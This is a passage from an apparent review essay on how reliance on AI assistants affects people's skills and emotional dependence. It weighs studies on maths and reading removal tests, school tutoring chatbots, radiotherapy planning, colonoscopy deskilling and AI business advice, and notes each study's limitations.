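Models like these show what could happen, and Huang and Vishnoi say theirs is not fitted to real behaviour. They describe a test in which researchers would record what share of their tasks people delegate, occasionally give them tasks to do alone, and see whether people who start on opposite sides of the estimated line diverge over time.

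### What follow-up studies have found

No study in this area has yet measured both delegation and unaided skill in the same people for long enough to see the whole loop. The existing follow-up studies mostly rely on people's own reports of how dependent they feel.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to talk to an assigned assistant for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters, such as stress at work or a difficult relationship. The other 60 used technology as they normally would. The first group's feelings of attachment to their assistant rose by 33 percentage points, but neither group became measurably more dependent.

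The 114 people whom Suh and colleagues surveyed a year later had taken part in this experiment. Their average dependence score, on a scale from 5 to 20, was 6.01 before the experiment, 6.33 after it, and 6.87 by August 2025. The rise over the first five weeks was too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise over the full 14 months was not. The change was still small, and scores went up for only 41% of participants.

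The change was hard to see after five weeks but visible after a year, as one would expect from a slow loop. If dependence fed on itself, though, it should have risen faster over time, and the score rose by 0.32 in the first five weeks but by only 0.54 in the following year. This is weak evidence against the loop, because the early figure is unreliable and being in an experiment may have briefly made people keener on AI.

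The five weeks of daily emotional conversations had no detectable effect on dependence a year later. The people assigned to them scored 7.06 and the others scored 6.58, a difference that could easily be chance. If small early differences often grew into large ones, as they can in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the gap might have been clearer. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

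The rise could also have other explanations. Everyone in the study could use AI, so there was no comparison group without it, and the assistants changed a great deal during the year. The scores are self-ratings and don't show whether anyone had lost a skill.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a study in which Subramanya and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers twice. Heavier users of generative AI were more dependent on it, and more dependent workers were more likely to feel that their skills had faded. The loop would produce this pattern, but the survey didn't test whether the workers' skills had actually declined.

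The same paper warns against assuming that long-term use always changes people's skills in the same direction. AI can take away practice at one task while adding practice at another, and the mix will depend on how people organise their work. The charity worker may write fewer applications from scratch but judge far more drafts than she used to. Whether this makes her better or worse at her job depends on which of these skills the job needs.

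### From practical to emotional use

A similar loop may affect whom people turn to for comfort. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that most people do not set out to get emotional support from an assistant. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague while explaining the situation, and gets a kind reply. The assistant is better at comforting them than they expected, and they remember this the next time they are upset.

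Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships at work, which often begin with a shared task. They describe the result as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. An assistant is available at three in the morning, when a friend is usually asleep, so each good experience with it makes contacting the friend seem like more trouble. According to surveys and company reports they cite, about a quarter of users have turned to AI for emotional support, though only about 3% of conversations with general assistants involve it.

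Their argument has two steps. Practical use has to lead to emotional use, and emotional use has to change whom people prefer to talk to. The best evidence concerns the second step and comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received an impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the third could talk about anything.

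At the start and end of the study, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report that among people given personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences showed almost no change among people given impersonal topics. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift, at least in what people say they prefer.

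The result is harder to reconcile with the first step. If practical conversations readily turned into emotional support, the people with impersonal topics should have shifted at least a little. But the test was weak, because few people talk about their troubles while discussing the history of technology. Helping people with their own emails would have been a better test.

Preferring an AI is different from depending on one. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence separately, by asking whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed without it. People given personal topics moved further towards preferring AI than people who chose their own topics, but after allowing for time spent, they ended up slightly less dependent and slightly lonelier.

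People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more emotionally dependent, lonelier and less sociable at the end of the study. This held after accounting for their initial scores, but participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The link between long daily use and emotional dependence was stronger for impersonal topics than for freely chosen ones, which supports the idea that people can become dependent without meaning to. Perhaps people can become attached to an assistant simply because it is useful, though the study was not designed to show why.

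Suh and colleagues found that people who were more motivated to use AI in 2024, for whatever reason, reported more problematic use a year later. Emotional use accounted for about 60% of that link, and frequency of use for about 18%. Emotional use helped explain the link even for people whose original motive was practical, such as finding information.

Suh and colleagues interpret this as a risk that practical use will drift into emotional use. But they asked about emotional use only in the final survey, so they couldn't measure whether it had changed. Some of these practical users may have been discussing their feelings with AI from the start. The questions also overlapped somewhat, since the scale for problematic use included an item about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, but the result held when the researchers removed that item.

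In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice, people felt closer to the model each day and became more willing to follow its advice, even when it had no memory of their past conversations. One group talked to a model with no information about them, another to a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third to a model with a profile based on a questionnaire. The two personalised groups were less willing to take advice at first, perhaps because it felt presumptuous for a model to have so much information about them so soon, but the gap then narrowed.

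When the model remembered earlier conversations, the number of personal details people shared with it grew faster. They did not describe the conversations as more intimate, so they may have been opening up more than they realised. This personalisation did not make people feel closer to the model or accept more impossible suggestions in the test at the end.

After the five days, people who had used the plain model or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who had used the questionnaire-based model did not show this drop. Akbulut and colleagues guess that a model working from a profile seems more like a machine and is therefore less of a substitute for a person. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the conversations. But if the drop is real, it could start the loop again,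 because asking a friend for help takes some nerve and people can get out of practice at it.

### When a growing reliance is a harm

An obvious objection is that people have always divided up work. A restaurant that buys its bread will end up with cooks who bake badly, but its customers may eat better. If an assistant is quicker at some tasks, it makes sense for people to hand them over and let those skills fade.

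The worked example supports this reply. After a year of declining skill, the person still averages 24.8 minutes per task, compared with 30 for someone who kept their full skill and never used the assistant. The assistant would have to be unavailable for about 29% of tasks before the person who never used it was faster on average, and few services fail that often. If finished tasks are all that matters, the person is better off using the assistant, and their growing reliance is not a harm in itself.

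Two further things would make it one. The first is a drawback that the person did not notice and so never weighed. They meant only to save a few minutes on each task, but they came to need 43 minutes without help and ended up slower than someone who had delegated only the longest tasks. The drawback may also lie outside the task. While writing applications, the charity worker used to work out what each project would cost and which parts could go wrong. If she thought she was handing over only the typing, she gave up this planning without meaning to.

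The second is that going back is hard. If the person in the example stopped delegating completely, their skill would recover by 0.02 a month, so it would take 15 months to regain what they lost in 12. At first, each task would take about 43 minutes instead of 25, which many employers would not accept for long. This may be too pessimistic, because people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. If a week of practice were enough to restore the skill, the loss would hardly matter, even if nobody had noticed it.

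Cooks who miss baking know they have stopped and can start again on a quiet morning. But the charity worker may not find out what she has lost until a funder asks her to explain the budget, and by then she may have three more applications due that month.

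## What people can do after the assistant is removed

The charity worker would discover how much she had lost only when she had to write without help. Researchers can create that situation with a removal test, in which some people practise with an assistant, others practise without it, and everyone is then tested without it. If researchers randomly choose who practises with the assistant, a gap in the final scores too large to be chance must come from how the groups practised.

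A gap of this kind can arise because the people with the assistant got worse, or because the people without it improved through practice that the others missed. Most of these experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Missed practice is closer to never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) than to deskilling (losing one).

### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. They knew that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer immediately.

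On those three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% in the group that never had it. They also skipped nearly twice as many.

Part of this gap probably came from how Liu and colleagues excluded participants, as they acknowledge. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which probably left more people who were weak at math among the AI users.

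The second experiment, with 667 people, replaced this rule with a pretest of three easy problems that everyone did alone. Similar shares of both groups then dropped out of the analysis. The comparison group also got a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the other group lost the assistant, in case losing part of the screen was itself distracting. The third experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions, five for practice and three for the test.

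| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The replication gives the better estimate of the effect on fractions. The gap of six percentage points is modest (d = 0.20) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), and it was about the same size among people who had solved every pretest problem.

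The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker. The difference in skipping rates in the replication could easily be due to chance (p = 0.239), so the claim depends on the first experiment, where the groups were not comparable, and the reading test, where each person answered only three questions. People who missed the practice may also have skipped the last problems because they found them harder, rather than because they were less willing to try.

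Another objection is that nobody earned anything for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues told participants they would be paid a flat fee, so they lost nothing by skipping questions. This can't explain the gap by itself, because the comparison group was paid the same way. But the gap might well be smaller if the answers mattered, since people who have something to lose may try harder after the assistant is removed.

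### School mathematics, with grades at stake

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, held over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

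The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included each problem's correct solution and a teacher's notes on common mistakes.

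During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those with books, a loss of about five points from an average of only 32 out of 100. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as those with books.

Having grades at stake did not prevent the harm and may have added to it. Practice counted toward the grade too, so students had a good reason to copy answers.

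GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only 51% of the time, so its wrong answers might have misled the students. Bastani and colleagues tested this by checking whether students did especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot tended to solve by a wrong method. They found no clear sign of this and concluded that students were mostly copying without learning much. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", but its users did not think they had learned any less.

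GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers, but it also had the correct solutions, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how much they gave away. The result therefore doesn't prove that hints are better than answers. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than people who had used a textbook, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice.

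### Hints and direct answers

In their replication, Liu and colleagues asked the AI users how they had used the assistant. The 61% of users who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these figures don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. People who ignored the assistant practised alone, like the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more. The assistant is unlikely to have caused this, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same could be true of people who asked for hints compared with people who asked for answers. The pretest found no significant difference between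 the groups, but it had only three easy problems, which makes it a crude measure of ability.

Experiments that steer a randomly chosen group of people towards one kind of use are more informative. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six in which everyone had the same AI tool but some learners also had, for example, a tutor that withheld answers, written advice on using AI, or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread in scores between people).

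The other two studies give reason for caution. In Bassner and colleagues' study, a tutor designed to guide students step by step produced about the same knowledge gains as ordinary ChatGPT. In Franco and colleagues' study, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores, which suggests that pasting fewer questions does not necessarily mean thinking harder about them.

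*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided use, unrestricted use and no use of a language model in an undergraduate statistics course. On one of the quizzes students took without help, the guided group scored about 16 points more than the unrestricted group and 23 points more than the group without AI. On the final exam, it scored about 14 points more than both, but all the exam differences and the quiz lead over the unrestricted group could be due to chance. Practice scores did not show this pattern, and the unrestricted group had the highest average in the last practice session.

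People can also change their habits while keeping the same assistant. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), giving learners feedback on how they used a language model led them to ask for fewer answers and do better on a later test. Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that hints leave people better able to work alone than answers do. The benefit depends on whether people use the hint to do some of the work themselves, which a change to the chatbot cannot guarantee.

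### Tests after days or weeks

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the assistant, and they say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Part of the effect could be annoyance at losing a convenient tool, and that annoyance might be gone by the next morning.

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), waited much longer to test people. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and half had to rely on sources such as textbooks, course notes and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and gave them a multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT users got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for the others.

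The ChatGPT users had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. The 6.5-point gap is closer to the effect of studying differently for the same length of time, while the 11-point gap is closer to what happens in ordinary life, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use an assistant.

This result calls for caution because only 85 of the 120 students came back for the test, and Barcaui did not check whether the other group had avoided AI. The test also covered the whole range of topics, although each student had prepared a presentation on only one, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the students' own preparation. Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he tested knowledge only once and assumed that everyone started at 100%. The ChatGPT users may instead have learned less,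 as Bergh and Vassar's programming students did.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks to study a different skill, telling real news from fake. In each of three sessions, at the beginning, middle and end, participants judged four headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

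Discussing an item with the chatbot raised participants' accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes. Over the same weeks, they increasingly agreed with the chatbot. Some participants who said in the first session that it had taught them nothing said in the last that it had taught them how to spot false information.

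Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's long-term ability to detect misinformation. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the conversations did not teach people to detect it themselves. The judgements people made at the start of each session, before any help, are a better measure of lasting skill. Scores on these fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. If people did worse only straight after using the chatbot, they may have been tired or still expecting it to check things for them. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so boredom with the task could explain some of the decline.

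The recorded conversations gave some support for using hints. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions more often tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (r = 0.29), though not while the chatbot was helping them. However, Rani and colleagues examined 21 features of the conversations, so a few would probably appear related to performance by chance.

### Studies in which unaided work improved

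Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of Liu and colleagues, using ChatGPT with no special tutoring instructions. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a test without AI, and correct answers earned tickets in a cash lottery.

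Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. In an unannounced test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Graders also gave slightly higher marks to the essays these students wrote without AI in the second session.

Cheating may have somewhat inflated the immediate gain. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules in the first test, and removing those who admitted it cut the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later, so cheating is less of a concern for the smaller gain measured then.

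One likely reason ChatGPT helped these students and harmed the others is the time they spent studying. Students with AI in this experiment studied for as long as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. Barcaui's students used ChatGPT to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well as they did.

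How much people learn also depends on the task. Someone who knows nothing about gene editing can learn from an explanation. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants already knew how to add fractions and mainly needed practice, so they had little to learn from an assistant that did the problems for them.

Most of the Middlebury students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% relied on it purely to do the work. The students who relied on it purely to do the work got much higher marks on their first essays than students without AI, but this advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. This fits the pattern among the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study, though the Middlebury group was only about six people.

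Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This makes it hard to argue that AI generally harms learning. The average is weaker evidence about everyday chatbots, because many experiments in this field test tools that researchers have adapted for teaching.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of adapted tools. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, and two of the researchers who had found harm in the Turkish school worked on it. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. In exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations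 when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students.

Students had the tools for a whole term, so this result partly answers the objection that a single session can't show the effects of longer use. But the range of plausible effects is wide, from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial measures the benefit of adding a well-designed tool rather than the benefit of using AI over using none. Some of the gain may also have come from instructors thinking harder about their courses. Most instructors designed the tools so that students had to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

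Smaller trials of AI tutors had similar results. In *StudentBench* (2026), an hour of AI tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate courses, produced gains equivalent to those from an hour with a human tutor. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that British students who revised for science exams with an AI tutor scored about 14 marks on a later test, compared with 11.4 for those who revised as usual. Nearly a third of the students never took that test, and more of these were from the ordinary revision group, which could have skewed the comparison.

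Some studies find neutral or mixed effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and showed no detectable change in skill afterwards. Contractor and Reyes report that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

Evidence on years of ordinary chatbot use is scarcer and less encouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The study relied on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to a chatbot and how closely they were supervised, rather than assigning them to use AI. This is weaker evidence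 of cause than a randomised trial, but it covers a far longer period than any of the trials.

### The calculator comparison

People who doubt that this matters often point to calculators. Many adults would do badly at long division without one, and hardly anyone considers that a crisis. A similar drop in performance after losing an AI assistant might be just as harmless.

Liu and colleagues reply that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, which builds on them. This is a good argument about children, but the study's participants were adults, most of whom have finished with school algebra. An adult who gets slower at dividing fractions has probably lost very little.

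Bastani and colleagues give two other reasons why ChatGPT is different. One is that it was unreliable, so people needed the underlying skill to catch its mistakes. That was true of a chatbot that got half its answers wrong in 2023, but today's assistants make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct answers, and people still did worse after it was removed. Reliability doesn't prevent this drop, but it does make it matter less.

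Their other reason, that AI covers a much wider range of intellectual work, is more persuasive. Barcaui similarly argues that a calculator takes over one specific task, while AI can also take over understanding and combining information. A decorator with a calculator still has to work out which walls to measure and how to allow for the windows. With an AI assistant, she can send a photograph and some dimensions and ask how much paint to buy. If she does this for every job, she gets less practice at both arithmetic and planning the work.

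None of the experiments by Liu, Bastani or Barcaui included a group that practised with a calculator, which would be a simple way to test whether AI affects people differently from a calculator. If calculator users did as badly on fractions afterwards as AI users, missed practice would be enough to explain the drop in scores. If AI users also gave up more often, that would be better evidence that AI affects people's willingness to try.

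## Experts, strategy and the skills needed to check the machine

Most of the people in those experiments were students, or adults doing school-level problems. Experts already have the skill, often after decades of practice, so their risk is losing it (deskilling) rather than never acquiring it (never-skilling). Deskilling could develop too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

### A year of cancer treatment planning

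*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system for planning radiotherapy at a North American hospital group with five sites. A radiotherapy plan has to give a tumour enough radiation to kill it while sparing the healthy organs nearby. Dosimetrists draw up the plans, physicists look after the machines, and doctors direct the treatment. The system, which the researchers call RadPlan, produced a first plan that staff could accept or adjust.

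The 42 participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and in 52 further sessions they asked staff to think aloud as they worked.

In the early months with RadPlan, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But the researchers noticed that one dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version. A physicist said the system's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. A senior doctor, who used to sense immediately when something was off in a complex plan, said this now happened less often.

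Nobody counted these changes as harm, because no errors followed and the plans stayed within acceptable limits. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. This was reasonable to ask at the time, since making fewer plans by hand may be a sensible way to use a good tool.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they were slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the hospital took RadPlan away. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of staff to make a plan from scratch. The staff managed it, but took longer than they used to.

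"Longer than it used to" is a judgement from memory, because the researchers did not report timings from before RadPlan arrived. They had no comparison department without AI, and workshops about losing skills may have encouraged people to notice losses. They also quote two physicists whose codes are missing from their own table of participants, which suggests some careless record-keeping. The study describes well how deskilling might look from the inside, but it can't show how much skill anyone lost.

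### How some staff tried to stay in practice

A minority of staff had found their own ways to maintain their skills. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. One doctor spent a session each week outlining tumours and organs by hand, and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI. Another took three instant approvals in a row as a sign to review a case with the AI off.

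The researchers also added a display to RadPlan that showed which colleagues had made earlier decisions, when, and why. Staff said seeing others override the AI made them less likely to follow it blindly. The display also showed facts that RadPlan did not have, such as visa restrictions that limited how long a foreign patient could stay for treatment.

Ehsan and colleagues did not measure whether any of these habits preserved skill. The coffee bet looks promising because it takes only a few minutes and makes people commit to a judgement before they see RadPlan's answer. But it rewards people for predicting that answer, which is the same as planning well only when RadPlan is right. Making a whole plan by hand is better practice but takes much longer. When a physicist argued for regular manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

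### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy has a routine measure of how well doctors do without AI, which the cancer-planning study lacked. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

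The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089), though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, but they did not measure motivation or attention.

The main criticism is that the two groups of patients were different. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but unrecorded differences can't be adjusted for, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations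 in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

Another figure from the study supports this explanation. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Deskilling could produce this result only if it outweighed the AI's help. A change in the patients would be a simpler explanation, although the difference could also be due to chance.

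Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. She also notes that the study included only 19 doctors, whose detection rates were low compared with the American target of 35%.

The drop was also very uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

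Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also object that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly in the study, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The point about adenomas per examination is weak. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the main result, but the measure is noisier, so the fall was not significant (p = 0.071).

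The second half is stronger, because advanced adenomas matter more to patients and the rate at which doctors found them did not change. The number of adenomas per affected patient also stayed about the same (1.91 before and 1.92 after). If doctors were overlooking individual adenomas, this number should have fallen a little, though the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they were.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as examining the whole bowel surface or judging which growths matter. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records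 of performance with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems the right description.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Mori also worked on a Norwegian study that looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the difference from their original rate almost disappeared once the researchers allowed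 for which doctors had done the examinations.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range still includes a drop of about five percentage points. They also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore fade after doctors stop using AI.

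A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), complicates this explanation. It followed one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors were using AI throughout, as in Poland. It reports that detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and that doctors who had started with higher detection rates improved. However, the study had no group that never used AI, and doctors may get better over three years anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

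Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. How much a smaller loss matters depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American health system for veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that received AI and fell slightly at sites that did not. If the AI is nearly always on, patients could benefit overall even if their doctors become somewhat worse without it.

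### Advice for business owners

Judgement is harder to study in business than in medicine, because a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma but not that a shop was right to cut its prices.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on AI business advice, which took place in Kenya in 2023. The researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. They randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others guides to running a business, which hardly anyone used.

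On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10% worse. Those that had been above the median may have gained more than 15%.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker performers were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or buying advertising. Stronger performers chose ideas that suited their business. A car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. The researchers based this explanation on a later analysis of messages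 and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in results.

The experiment shows that people need judgement to benefit from open-ended advice. The researchers never took the assistant away and retested the owners, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice weakens judgement. The harm to weaker performers looks like overreliance rather than dependence. It might be smaller with a current assistant, which could look at a shop's accounts before recommending a price cut.

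In an experiment published in 2024, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used ChatGPT on data-science tasks outside their usual expertise. They did much better than colleagues without it, but the advantage disappeared when they had to answer technical questions alone. They had never had data-science skills, so they had not lost any. But a manager who saw only their finished work could easily have thought they had learned data science.

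Practice designed for teaching may work better. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on a final business plan, compared with 60.5% for those who did not. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the comparison group had 16 students. The students were also scored on writing a plan, which is easier to assess than running a business.

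None of these studies shows what years of AI advice do to strategic judgement, so claims that it improves or weakens that judgement in the long run are still guesses. To find out, researchers would have to follow founders or managers who used AI to different degrees, then see how well they made decisions without it. This would be difficult because people make few major strategic decisions, and the results can take years to appear and are affected by luck.

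### A founder's three requests

An invented example shows what such a study would need to look for. Nadia runs a company that rents cargo bikes to shops, and she wants to expand to a second city. She writes a four-page plan and asks an assistant to criticise it. The assistant points out that she has assumed shops will rent as many bikes in January as in June, and she corrects this. It also warns that shops may prefer vans, but she rejects this because she has spoken to 20 shopkeepers and knows that most of them can't park one.

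Six months later she has to change her prices. She is busier now, so she describes the situation to the assistant and asks for options. It gives her five, and she picks a monthly subscription. She still compares the options, but she no longer comes up with them. If the best idea for her company is to sell the bikes and charge for repairs, and that isn't on the list, she probably won't notice.

The following year she asks the assistant to write the whole plan. It is well organised and probably better than the one she would have written. She changes two dates and sends it to her investors.

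Each request saved her time and left her less of the thinking to do. For the first plan, she had to identify the problem, think of a solution and predict what would happen. When the second city brought in less money than she had predicted, she could look back at her plan and see which assumption was wrong. If the third plan fails, she will learn that the assistant's forecast was wrong, but she will learn much less about her own judgement because she never made a forecast.

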